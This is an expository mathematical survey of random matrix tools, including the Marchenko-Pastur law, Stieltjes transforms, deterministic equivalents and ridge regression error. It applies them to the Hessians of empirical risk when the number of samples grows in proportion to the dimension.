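# Random matrix tools for high-dimensional loss landscapes when samples and dimension grow in proportion

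## What changes when there are only a few samples per dimension?

The loss landscape of a model is its average error on the training data as a function of its parameters. Gradient descent and its variants move downhill on this landscape, so its local shape determines where they go and how fast. The matrix that describes the local curvature is large and depends on randomly sampled data, so we can study it with random matrix theory, which deals with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries.

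Scaling laws, the empirical rules that relate a model's error to its size and its training data, imply that prediction is best when the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2026) gives this as a reason to drop the textbook assumption that there are far more samples than parameters. The mathematical version of this situation is the proportional limit, in which the number of samples $n$ and the dimension $d$ both go to infinity while the number of samples per dimension, $\alpha = n/d$, stays fixed. Most of the interesting behaviour occurs when $\alpha$ is a small number such as 2 or 4.

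### The empirical risk and its curvature

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ features and $y_i$ is a label. The parameter $\theta$ is also a vector of length $d$, and the loss on a sample depends on $\theta$ only through the inner product $x_i \cdot \theta$. Linear and logistic regression both have this form. The empirical risk is the average loss:

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i\cdot\theta,\; y_i).$$

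Differentiating once and then again gives the gradient and the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla \hat R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(x_i\cdot\theta, y_i)\,x_i, \qquad \nabla^2 \hat R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''(x_i\cdot\theta, y_i)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

The primes denote derivatives in the first argument. Each sample adds to the Hessian the matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ times a number $\ell''$, its curvature weight. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(x_i\cdot\theta - y_i)^2$, every weight equals 1, so for any $\theta$ the Hessian is the sample covariance matrix $S = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ of zero-mean features. Linear regression is therefore the clearest setting for isolating the effect of having few samples.

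Near a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, the eigenvalues of the Hessian determine how gradient descent behaves. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ repeatedly replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta\nabla\hat R(\theta)$, so each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by approximately $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive and the step is not too large, the displacement shrinks, and it shrinks faster for larger $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the factor is close to 1 and the parameter hardly moves in that direction for a long time. If $\lambda$ is negative, the factor exceeds 1, so any small displacement grows and the algorithm moves away from the stationary point along that eigenvector. The point is a local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive, but even one negative eigenvalue gives a direction in which the loss decreases.

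### Why many samples give the population Hessian, and a few do not

The population risk $R(\theta)$, the expected value of $\hat R(\theta)$, is the loss averaged over infinitely many samples. Each entry of the empirical Hessian is an average of $n$ independent terms, so it differs from its population value by order $1/\sqrt n$. When $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, the number of entries is also fixed, so the whole matrix converges to the population Hessian.

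A version of this also holds when $d$ grows slowly enough relative to $n$. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved under technical conditions that the gradient and Hessian of the empirical risk stay within a constant times $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ of their population counterparts, simultaneously for all $\theta$ in a ball. It follows that if the population Hessian has no eigenvalue near zero at any stationary point, then once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\log d$, the stationary points of the empirical risk match those of the population risk one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles.

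With $n/d$ fixed at $\alpha$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{\log n/\alpha}$, which grows with $n$ and guarantees nothing. A sharper proof would not help, because the convergence itself fails. Take features with independent standard Gaussian entries, so that the population covariance is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1. Couillet and Debbah (2011), in *Signal Processing in Large Systems*, consider the case $d = 2n$. Every diagonal entry of $S$ converges to 1 and every off-diagonal entry to 0. Yet $S$ is a sum of $n$ rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most $n = d/2$, and at least half of its eigenvalues are exactly zero at every size. The error in each entry vanishes as $d$ grows, but the combined effect of all $d^2$ errors on the eigenvalues does not.

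### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The eigenvalues of $S$ miss their population value of 1 in a predictable way. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that in the proportional limit they fill the interval between

$$\lambda_- = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2$$

with density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\pi x}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-x)(x-\lambda_-)} .$$

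When $\alpha < 1$ there is also a point mass of size $1-\alpha$ at zero. The Gaussian assumption matters little. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2025) explains that the law depends only on the mean and variance of the entries, as long as the entries are independent and their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Correlations between features change the law.

| Samples per dimension $\alpha$ | Lower edge $\lambda_-$ | Upper edge $\lambda_+$ | Share of eigenvalues at zero |
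|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | none |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | none |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | none |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | none |
| 1/2 | 0.17 | 5.83 | one half |

For $\alpha = 4$, $1/\sqrt\alpha = 0.5$, so the edges of the spectrum are $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, so gradient descent on the squared loss converges nine times faster in one direction than in another, even though the population risk has the same curvature in every direction. For $\alpha = 2$ the ratio is about 34. The interval between the edges narrows slowly as data accumulate, because its half-width is $2/\sqrt\alpha$. Couillet and Debbah give the example of an array of 100 antennas, for which it takes about 10,000 observations to reduce the eigenvalue errors to the order of a tenth.

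At $\alpha = 1$ the lower edge touches zero and the density diverges there, so the sample covariance has arbitrarily small positive eigenvalues. With fewer samples than dimensions, a share $1-\alpha$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the rest move away from zero. This makes $\alpha = 1$ the worst case for learning from noisy data, a result Advani and Saxe (2017) derived in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* for a linear model trained by gradient descent on noisy linear labels. In suitable units of time, the initial error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, while the error from fitting the noise in the labels approaches a variance proportional to $1/\lambda$. Directions with small positive eigenvalues are therefore the slowest to learn and eventually contribute the most error from noise. Where the eigenvalue is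 exactly zero, the parameter keeps its initial value, so it does not fit the noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) includes the same frozen directions in its error formula for two-layer networks and notes that small initial weights keep their contribution negligible.

### The Stieltjes transform

Most of the spectra in this subject have no density as explicit as $\rho$. What random matrix theory supplies instead is an equation for the Stieltjes transform, a function that encodes the whole spectrum. For a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $S$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and a complex number $z$ that is not one of them, it is

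$$m(z) = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d \frac{1}{\lambda_j - z} = \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\,(S-zI)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $(S-zI)^{-1}$ is the resolvent of $S$. To recover the density at a real point $x$, evaluate $m$ just above the real axis, at $z = x+i\varepsilon$. The imaginary part of each term is then $\varepsilon/((\lambda_j-x)^2+\varepsilon^2)$, a narrow bump around $\lambda_j$ with area $\pi$. The average of these bumps is a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues, and hence

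$$\rho(x) = \frac1\pi\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\operatorname{Im}\, m(x+i\varepsilon).$$

Couillet and Debbah outline how Marchenko and Pastur found an equation for $m$. All $d$ coordinates have the same distribution, so it suffices to study the first diagonal entry of the resolvent. Let $u$ be the vector of the $n$ observed values of the first feature, divided by $\sqrt n$, and let $W$ be the $n\times(d-1)$ matrix of the other features on the same scale. Inverting in blocks gives

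$$\left[(S-zI)^{-1}\right]_{11} = \frac{1}{-z - z\,u^\top (WW^\top - zI)^{-1}u}.$$

Now $u$ is independent of $W$ and its entries have variance $1/n$. For large $n$ the quadratic form in the denominator is therefore close to $\frac1n\mathrm{tr}(WW^\top-zI)^{-1}$, and this trace is almost $m(z)$ again. Dropping one feature changes an average over eigenvalues by a vanishing amount, and the $n\times n$ matrix $WW^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as its $d \times d$ counterpart, with a different number of zeros. Counting the zeros turns the trace into $m/\alpha - (1-1/\alpha)/z$. Substituting this leaves an equation with $m$ on both sides:

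$$m = \frac{1}{1-\frac1\alpha - z - \frac{z m}{\alpha}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad z m^2 + (1-\alpha+\alpha z)\,m + \alpha = 0 .$$

This equation is quadratic in $m$, with discriminant $\alpha^2(z-\lambda_-)(z-\lambda_+)$. Between the two edges the discriminant is negative, so the roots are complex, and dividing the positive imaginary part by $\pi$ gives the Marchenko-Pastur density. Outside the edges both roots are real and the density is zero. At $\alpha = 4$ and $x = 1$, the equation is $m^2+m+4=0$, with roots $(-1\pm i\sqrt{15})/2$. The positive imaginary part is 1.94, so the density is 0.62.

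### Bulk and outliers

The bulk of the spectrum is the continuous mass of eigenvalues in the limit. For independent features and $\alpha=4$, it runs from 0.25 to 2.25. An outlier is an isolated eigenvalue that stays at a distance from the bulk as $n$ and $d$ grow. If one direction of the feature space has variance 4 and all others have variance 1, then at $\alpha=4$ the sample covariance has one eigenvalue near 4.33, well above the bulk's upper edge at 2.25. A single eigenvalue is only a fraction $1/d$ of the total, which vanishes in the limit, so the bulk is the same with or without it. The equation for $m$ alone therefore cannot rule out outliers. When the covariance is the identity and the entries of the features have a finite fourth moment, a separate theorem shows that no eigenvalue remains at a fixed distance outside the bulk once $n$ and $d$ are large.

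Theorists divided spectra into these two parts before deep learning researchers did. In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues trace the division's use for neural networks to experiments by Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun about a decade ago. After training, the Hessians had a bulk near zero that depended on the architecture and a few outliers that depended on the data. Theory now recovers part of this picture in simple networks. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the spectrum of the Hessian along the gradient descent path follows a generalized Marchenko-Pastur law, modified only by outliers.

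### Index models and summary statistics

Outliers matter because they can carry information about whatever produced the labels, and the standard models for labels keep that information in very few directions. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, define a multi-index model as one where the expected label is a function, called the link function, of a few linear projections of the features. The number of projections stays fixed as $d$ grows. For example, a two-layer network with three hidden units could compute the label from a thousand inputs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) singles out the committee machine, where the link function is separable across the projections. A single-index model has just one hidden direction $\theta^*$. Two-class logistic regression is an example, since the probability of a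 "yes" depends only on $x\cdot\theta^*$.

In such models, a few numbers, called summary statistics, can describe a point in a high-dimensional space. One example is the overlap $\theta\cdot\theta^*$ between the parameter and the hidden direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, used the term for quantities such as overlaps with true directions and norms of the parameters. They proved that, under regularity conditions, these numbers follow a closed system of differential equations while stochastic gradient descent runs on fresh samples. The 2025 paper on mixture models showed that the same numbers also determine the limiting spectrum of the Hessian. When the data come from three Gaussian clusters and the model has three parameter vectors, the relevant statistics are the 21 distinct inner products among the three cluster means and three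 parameter vectors, including each vector with itself, for any $d$.

For a single-index model with Gaussian features, when $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ have length 1, the population squared-error risk depends on the $d$-dimensional parameter $\theta$ only through the overlap $q = \theta\cdot\theta^*$. Bruna and Hsu write this risk, up to constants, as minus a power series in $q$ with non-negative coefficients.

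### Phase retrieval

A recurring test case for non-convex losses is phase retrieval, the task of recovering a direction $\theta^*$ from the squared projections $(x_i\cdot\theta^*)^2$. The name comes from optics and imaging, where detectors record the intensity of a wave and lose its phase. With real numbers only a sign goes missing, so Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, remark that "sign retrieval" would be the more exact term. It is a single-index model with link function $g(t) = t^2$. They use the loss

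$$\ell_a(y, y^*) = \frac{(y^2-y^{*2})^2}{a + y^{*2}}, \qquad y = x\cdot\theta,\quad y^* = x\cdot\theta^*,$$

with a constant $a>0$ and with $\theta$ restricted to vectors of length 1.

The loss cannot be convex in $\theta$, because $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ both fit the data perfectly while their midpoint, the zero vector, does not. Its second derivative in the predicted projection $y$ is $(12y^2-4y^{*2})/(a+y^{*2})$, where $y^*$ is the true projection. This is negative whenever $|y|$ is less than about $0.58|y^*|$. The denominator keeps this curvature above $-4$. Without it, rare samples with very large true projections would contribute strongly negative curvature, and the bulk of the Hessian would have no sharp lower edge. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, call that edge crucial to their analysis, because an outlier below the bulk can be identified only if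 the bulk has a definite lower edge.

With infinitely many samples the problem is easy. For the plain loss $(y^2-y^{*2})^2$, the population risk on the unit sphere is $4(1-q^2)$, and its only minima are the two correct answers, $q = \pm 1$. A random starting point in high dimension has overlap $q$ close to zero. At $q=0$, the curvature along the sphere is $-8$ towards $\theta^*$ and zero in the other $d-2$ directions. The normalised loss has the same structure, with a different negative curvature towards $\theta^*$. When the number of samples per dimension $\alpha$ is fixed, the $d-2$ zero eigenvalues of the Hessian spread into a bulk containing both signs, and whether the direction towards the signal still stands out from this bulk depends on $\alpha$.

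## How do correlations between features change the spectrum of a covariance matrix?

The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to features that are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Most data don't meet these conditions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, have similar brightness, so the data vary a lot along some directions of feature space and hardly at all along others. The simplest model of such data is the correlated Gaussian design, in which each sample is $x_i = \Sigma^{1/2} g_i$. Here $g_i$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and $\Sigma$ is the population covariance, the matrix that $S$ would approach with unlimited data.

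Rotating the coordinates does not change the distribution of $g_i$, so the distribution of the eigenvalues of $S$ depends on $\Sigma$ only through the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Write $t$ for an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and $\langle f(t)\rangle$ for the average of $f$ over all $d$ eigenvalues. Marchenko and Pastur gave an equation that determines the sample spectrum from the population spectrum. Dobriban (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, credits the simpler form below to Jack Silverstein.

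### Removing one sample

The derivation of the Marchenko-Pastur law singled out one feature, which worked because all features had the same distribution. With a general $\Sigma$ they do not, but the samples still do. Liao and Mahoney therefore remove a sample instead. Let $G = (S - zI)^{-1}$ be the resolvent, and let $G_{-i}$ be the same matrix computed without sample $i$. The two differ by the inverse of a rank-one change, for which the Sherman-Morrison formula gives

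$$G x_i = \frac{G_{-i}\,x_i}{1 + \frac1n x_i^\top G_{-i}\, x_i}.$$

The vector $x_i$ is independent of $G_{-i}$, so the quadratic form in the denominator has mean $\frac1n \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma G_{-i})$. Its variance is of order $d/n^2$, which vanishes in the proportional limit. Putting the sample back changes the trace by a negligible amount. For large $n$ the quadratic form is therefore close to the same number for every sample:

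$$\delta(z) = \frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma G).$$

A lemma in *Critical tensor covariance at the Marchenko-Pastur threshold* (2026) shows that the denominator has modulus at least $\operatorname{Im} z/|z|$ when $z$ has a positive imaginary part, so it cannot vanish there.

By definition $GS - zG = I$, and $GS$ is the average of $G x_i x_i^\top$ over the samples. Sherman-Morrison turns each term into $G_{-i}x_ix_i^\top/(1+\delta)$. Since $x_i$ is independent of $G_{-i}$, the factor $x_i x_i^\top$ averages to $\Sigma$, and replacing $G_{-i}$ by $G$ costs an error of order $1/n$. What remains is $G\Sigma/(1+\delta) - zG \approx I$, or

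$$G \approx \left(\frac{\Sigma}{1+\delta} - zI\right)^{-1}.$$

Taking the trace against $\Sigma$ gives an equation for $\delta$ alone. It becomes tidier in terms of the companion matrix, the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $x_i\cdot x_j/n$. Its Stieltjes transform is the expression $\tilde m = m/\alpha - (1-1/\alpha)/z$ from the earlier derivation. Each diagonal entry of its resolvent equals $-1/z$ divided by the Sherman-Morrison denominator, so $\tilde m = -1/(z(1+\delta))$. Eliminating $\delta$ gives the generalized Marchenko-Pastur equation:

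$$z = -\frac{1}{\tilde m} + \frac1\alpha\left\langle \frac{t}{1+t\,\tilde m}\right\rangle .$$

When every $t$ equals 1, this is equivalent to the quadratic equation for independent features. Physicists call the same argument the cavity method. For example, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) derives "cavity equations" by removing one sample from a covariance matrix.

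Apart from independence, the argument uses only the fact that the quadratic form concentrates near its mean. *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without this property, in which each standard Gaussian vector is multiplied by its own random scale, chosen so that the covariance is still the identity. Every one-dimensional projection still has light tails, but the quadratic form varies with the squared scale, and the Marchenko-Pastur law can fail. Unequal curvature weights rescale the samples in a similar way, so the Hessian of a general loss needs a different equation.

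### What the deterministic equivalent adds

The derivation produced more than a spectrum. It approximated the whole resolvent by a non-random matrix, its deterministic equivalent:

$$G(z) \;\approx\; -\frac1z\left(I + \tilde m\,\Sigma\right)^{-1}.$$

The approximation holds for traces $\frac1d\mathrm{tr}(AG)$ and for products $a^\top G b$ when the matrix $A$ and the vectors $a$ and $b$ are bounded and fixed in advance. It does not hold in operator norm, because $G$ stays random at every size.

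With $\omega = -1/\tilde m$, the right-hand side becomes $\frac{\omega}{z}(\Sigma - \omega I)^{-1}$. So the sample covariance's resolvent at $z$ behaves like the population covariance's resolvent at a different point $\omega$, multiplied by $\omega/z$. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (Cheng, 2026) calls $\omega$ the effective spectral parameter.

The eigenvalues alone do not reveal where the eigenvectors of $S$ point. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and let $b$ be a fixed unit vector. Then

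$$b^\top G(z)\, b = \sum_k \frac{(b\cdot v_k)^2}{\lambda_k - z},$$

which is the Stieltjes transform of a distribution that puts weight $(b\cdot v_k)^2$ at $\lambda_k$. If $b$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $t$, the deterministic equivalent sets this function to $\omega/(z(t-\omega))$. It therefore shows how a population direction spreads over the sample eigenvectors. The ordinary Stieltjes transform averages over all directions and loses this information.

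### Solving the equation and finding the edges

The density of $S$ at a point $x$ is $\alpha \operatorname{Im}\tilde m/\pi$, where $\tilde m$ is the root with positive imaginary part at $z = x + i\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. The obvious method is to start from a guess in the upper half-plane and repeatedly replace $\tilde m$ by

$$-\left(z - \frac1\alpha\left\langle\frac{t}{1+t\tilde m}\right\rangle\right)^{-1}.$$

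This converges, but slowly when $\varepsilon$ is small, and it has to be restarted at every $x$. Dobriban's program Spectrode runs the iteration once in each interval of the spectrum and then follows the solution along the real axis by solving a differential equation for $\tilde m$. In a test on the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law with a target precision of $10^{-5}$, Spectrode took under half a second, while the plain iteration took about 5,000 seconds and got roughly one digit right.

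Finding the edges requires only real numbers. In terms of $\omega$ the equation is

$$z(\omega) = \omega + \frac1\alpha\left\langle\frac{t\,\omega}{\omega - t}\right\rangle .$$

Outside the spectrum $\tilde m$ is real, and it increases with $z$ because its derivative is an average of $1/(\lambda-z)^2$. So $\omega$ increases with $z$ there, and $z(\omega)$ must be an increasing function. Silverstein and Choi proved the converse in 1995: wherever $z(\omega)$ increases on the real line, its values lie outside the spectrum of the companion matrix. The edges are therefore the values of $z$ at the points where the slope is zero, and the slope is zero when

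$$\left\langle \frac{t^2}{(\omega-t)^2}\right\rangle = \alpha .$$

### An example with two variances

Suppose half the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1 and the other half are 10. The edge condition is

$$\frac{1}{(\omega-1)^2} + \frac{100}{(\omega-10)^2} = 2\alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 4$ the equation for the edges has four solutions, $\omega = 0.618,\ 1.388,\ 6.457$ and $13.537$. Inserting them into $z(\omega)$ shows that the spectrum consists of two intervals, $[0.333, 1.634]$ and $[4.327, 18.456]$, each containing half the eigenvalues. Inside the intervals, $\tilde m$ solves a cubic equation. At $x = 1$ this is $10\tilde m^3 + 18.5\tilde m^2 + 10.625\tilde m + 1 = 0$, with complex roots $-0.867 \pm 0.331i$, so the density there is $4 \times 0.331/\pi = 0.42$.

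| Samples per dimension $\alpha$ | Lower interval | Upper interval | Largest eigenvalue / smallest | Gradient steps to shrink the slowest error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.56 to 1.43 | 6.09 to 15.03 | 27 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.33 to 1.63 | 4.33 to 18.46 | 55 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.13 to 1.79 | 2.81 to 22.77 | 176 | 203 |
| 1 | one interval, 0 to 29.67 | (merged) | unbounded | unbounded |

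As $\alpha$ falls, the intervals widen until they meet. Between $\omega = 1$ and $\omega = 10$, the average in the edge condition has a minimum of 1.108, at $\omega \approx 2.60$. When $\alpha$ reaches this minimum, the intervals touch at $x \approx 1.75$. Below it, the edge condition has no solutions in this range, so there is no gap. With one sample per dimension ($\alpha = 1$), a histogram of the sample eigenvalues would show a single mass, even though the population has two variances that differ by a factor of ten.

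For a population split evenly between variances $s$ and $t$, the same calculation puts the threshold at

$$\alpha = \frac{(s^{2/3}+t^{2/3})^3}{2(t-s)^2}.$$

Separating variances 1 and 2 takes 8.7 samples per dimension, and closer variances need far more. In one of Dobriban's examples, half the population spectrum is ten point masses at 2, 3, ..., 11 and the other half is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5. With 100 samples per dimension, all eleven groups are separate, but the two rightmost nearly touch.

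The deterministic equivalent also shows how much the two groups of eigenvectors mix. Integrating $\omega/(z(t-\omega))$ around the upper interval gives the share of a variance-1 direction that lies along the upper eigenvectors, which is 1.8% at $\alpha = 4$ and 4.1% at $\alpha = 2$. So at $\alpha = 4$ the sample eigenvalues are far from 1 and 10, but each group of sample eigenvectors still spans nearly the same subspace as the corresponding population eigenvectors.

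### The slowest direction of gradient descent

For least squares, the sample covariance is the Hessian, so the table describes the loss landscape directly. The last column is for gradient descent with the best constant step size, $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$. Gradient descent takes 12 steps to shrink the error in the slowest direction tenfold on the population risk, and 64 steps on the empirical risk with four samples per dimension.

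At $\alpha = 4$, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is 55, which is less than the 90 obtained by multiplying the population ratio, 10, by the ratio of 9 that sampling alone produces. The difference arises mostly because the smallest eigenvalue is 0.33 and not 0.25. The variance-1 directions make up only half the dimensions, so they have more samples per dimension than the whole matrix does. To a good approximation, the $d/2$ high-variance directions use up $d/2$ of the $4d$ samples, leaving $3.5d$ samples for the other $d/2$ directions, a ratio of 7. The Marchenko-Pastur law for ratio 7, scaled by $7/8$, has support from 0.34 to 1.66, close to the exact interval.

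The advantage disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Expanding the edge condition around $\omega = 0$ shows that, just above $\alpha = 1$, the smallest eigenvalue is approximately

$$\lambda_{\min} \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{4\,\langle 1/t\rangle}.$$

The lower edge of the sample covariance spectrum goes to zero for every invertible $\Sigma$ as the ratio of dimension to sample size approaches 1. Near that limit, the edge depends on $\Sigma$ through the average of $1/t$ over its eigenvalues $t$, which the smallest eigenvalues dominate. A few directions with variance 0.001 can therefore slow gradient descent much more than the same number with large variance.

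### Ridge regression and the error peak

The deterministic equivalent also gives the error of a fitted linear model. Suppose the labels are $y_i = x_i\cdot\theta^*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ returns $\hat\theta = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_i x_iy_i$. Averaged over the noise, its excess error on a new sample is

$$\lambda^2\,\theta^{*\top}(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\theta^* \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma S(S+\lambda I)^{-2}\right].$$

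The first term is the squared bias and the second the variance. Both contain the resolvent at $z=-\lambda$, where $\omega$ is a negative number $-\lambda_*$. The positive number $\lambda_*$, the effective regularization, solves

$$\lambda = \lambda_*\left(1 - \frac1\alpha\left\langle\frac{t}{t+\lambda_*}\right\rangle\right),$$

and the deterministic equivalent of $\lambda(S+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is $\lambda_*(\Sigma+\lambda_* I)^{-1}$.

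The variance takes two lines. The trace in it is the derivative of $\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}[\Sigma(S+\lambda I)^{-1}]$ with respect to $\lambda$. The equivalent of that expression is $\lambda_*\mathrm{tr}[\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda_* I)^{-1}]$, which equals $n(\lambda_*-\lambda)$ by the equation for $\lambda_*$. So the variance is $\sigma^2(d\lambda_*/d\lambda - 1)$, and differentiating the equation for $\lambda_*$ gives

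$$\frac{d\lambda_*}{d\lambda} = \frac{1}{1-J}, \qquad J = \frac1\alpha\left\langle\frac{t^2}{(t+\lambda_*)^2}\right\rangle .$$

For the bias, add a small multiple $s\Sigma$ to $S$ and differentiate the resolvent with respect to $s$, which produces two resolvents with $\Sigma$ between them. The equivalent depends on $s$ directly and also through $\delta$, and the indirect part contributes the same factor $1/(1-J)$. The total is

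$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\lambda_*^2\,\theta^{*\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda_* I)^{-2}\theta^* + \sigma^2 J}{1-J}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the error of ridge regression with unlimited data and the larger penalty $\lambda_*$. Limited data thus act like extra regularization, and the factor $1/(1-J)$ scales up the whole numerator. Cheng derives the same formula, and *The φ Curve* (2025) credits a version for finite samples to Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024).

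Without a penalty, when $\alpha > 1$, $\lambda_*$ is zero and $J = 1/\alpha$, so the error is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$, which does not depend on the covariance. When $\alpha < 1$, the solution tends to the minimum-norm solution as the penalty goes to zero. This is the shortest parameter vector that fits the data exactly. In this limit $\lambda_*$ stays positive and solves $\langle t/(t+\lambda_*)\rangle = \alpha$. For independent features the error is $(1-\alpha)\|\theta^*\|^2 + \sigma^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

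With half the variances at 1 and half at 10, and $\alpha = 1/2$, the solution is $\lambda_* = \sqrt{10}$ and the noise contributes $1.74\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for independent features. By Jensen's inequality, unequal variances always raise this term when $\alpha < 1$. The bias is 16% of the signal's variance if $\theta^*$ points in a variance-10 direction, but 158% if it points in a variance-1 direction, so in that case the model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

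The noise term diverges as $\alpha$ approaches 1 from either side, so more data can make the model worse. With independent features, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\|\theta^*\| = 1$, the error rises from 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 1.0 at $\alpha = 0.9$. Liao and Mahoney simulated this setting with 512 features, and their results matched the predicted curves, including the peak. A penalty removes the divergence because it keeps $J$ below 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives an error of about 16 for $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and 0.27 for $\lambda = 0.1$. On the training inputs, the unpenalized model's error is $\sigma^2/\alpha$ for all $\alpha > 1$, with no peak.

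### Other routes to the same equation

Free probability treats $S$ as a product, $\Sigma^{1/2}W\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $W$ is the sample covariance of the $g_i$. The eigenvectors of $W$ point in random directions relative to those of $\Sigma$, so the spectrum of $S$ depends only on the spectra of $W$ and $\Sigma$. Free multiplicative convolution combines the two spectra by multiplying a function of each, called the S-transform. For the Marchenko-Pastur law, the S-transform is $1/(1+y/\alpha)$. This method suits products of several random matrices and gives moments quickly. For example, the mean squared eigenvalue of $S$ is $\langle t^2\rangle + \langle t\rangle^2/\alpha$.

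*auto-fpt* (2025) is a tool that automates free-probability calculations, with ridge regression on correlated Gaussian features as its running example. A single scalar equation is not enough when samples have different variance profiles. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) handles that case using free probability with amalgamation over the diagonal, a matrix-valued extension of the theory.

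Physicists often use the replica method. They write a determinant as a Gaussian integral, average integer powers of it over the data, and extrapolate the power to zero. The answer is an extremum over a few scalars. For the sample covariance it is

$$\frac1d\log\det(S+\lambda I) \approx \operatorname*{extr}_{\kappa,\,\delta}\Big\{\langle\log(\lambda+\kappa t)\rangle + \alpha\log(1+\delta) - \alpha\kappa\delta\Big\}.$$

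Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $\kappa = 1/(1+\delta)$ and $\delta = \frac1\alpha\langle t/(\lambda+\kappa t)\rangle$, the same equations we get by removing one sample, at $z = -\lambda$. The method is most useful for log-determinants and for losses that are not quadratic. Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, use an expression of this type for the Hessian of a loss on correlated data. They also caution that a crucial part of the physics toolkit yields only conjectures, although mathematicians have since proved many of them.

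Diagrammatic methods expand the resolvent in powers of $S$ and average each term by pairing the Gaussian variables. Pairings whose lines cross are smaller by powers of $1/d$, and summing the rest gives the fixed-point equation. The discarded terms are the finite-size corrections, so the method is convenient for computing fluctuations and products of several resolvents.

### Error bounds and infinite-dimensional features

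The limit theorems do not state how large $n$ must be, and they assume that $n/d$ converges. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, need only that the ratio stays between two positive constants. They assume that the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ stays bounded and that $x_i = \Sigma^{1/2}g_i$, where the entries of $g_i$ are independent with bounded fourth moments but need not be Gaussian. For a fixed matrix $\Theta$, the error of the deterministic equivalent in $\mathrm{tr}(\Theta G)$ is then of order $\|\Theta\|_F/\sqrt n$, where $\|\Theta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gives $1/\sqrt n$ for $b^\top G b$ with a unit vector $b$, and $1/n$ for the normalized trace. They also found a counterexample to an averaging lemma in a 2011 paper by Rubio and Mestre on deterministic equivalents, and proved bounds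 to replace it for sample covariance matrices. *Resolvent convergence under heterogeneous second-moment profiles and quadratic-form control* (2021) lets each sample have its own covariance.

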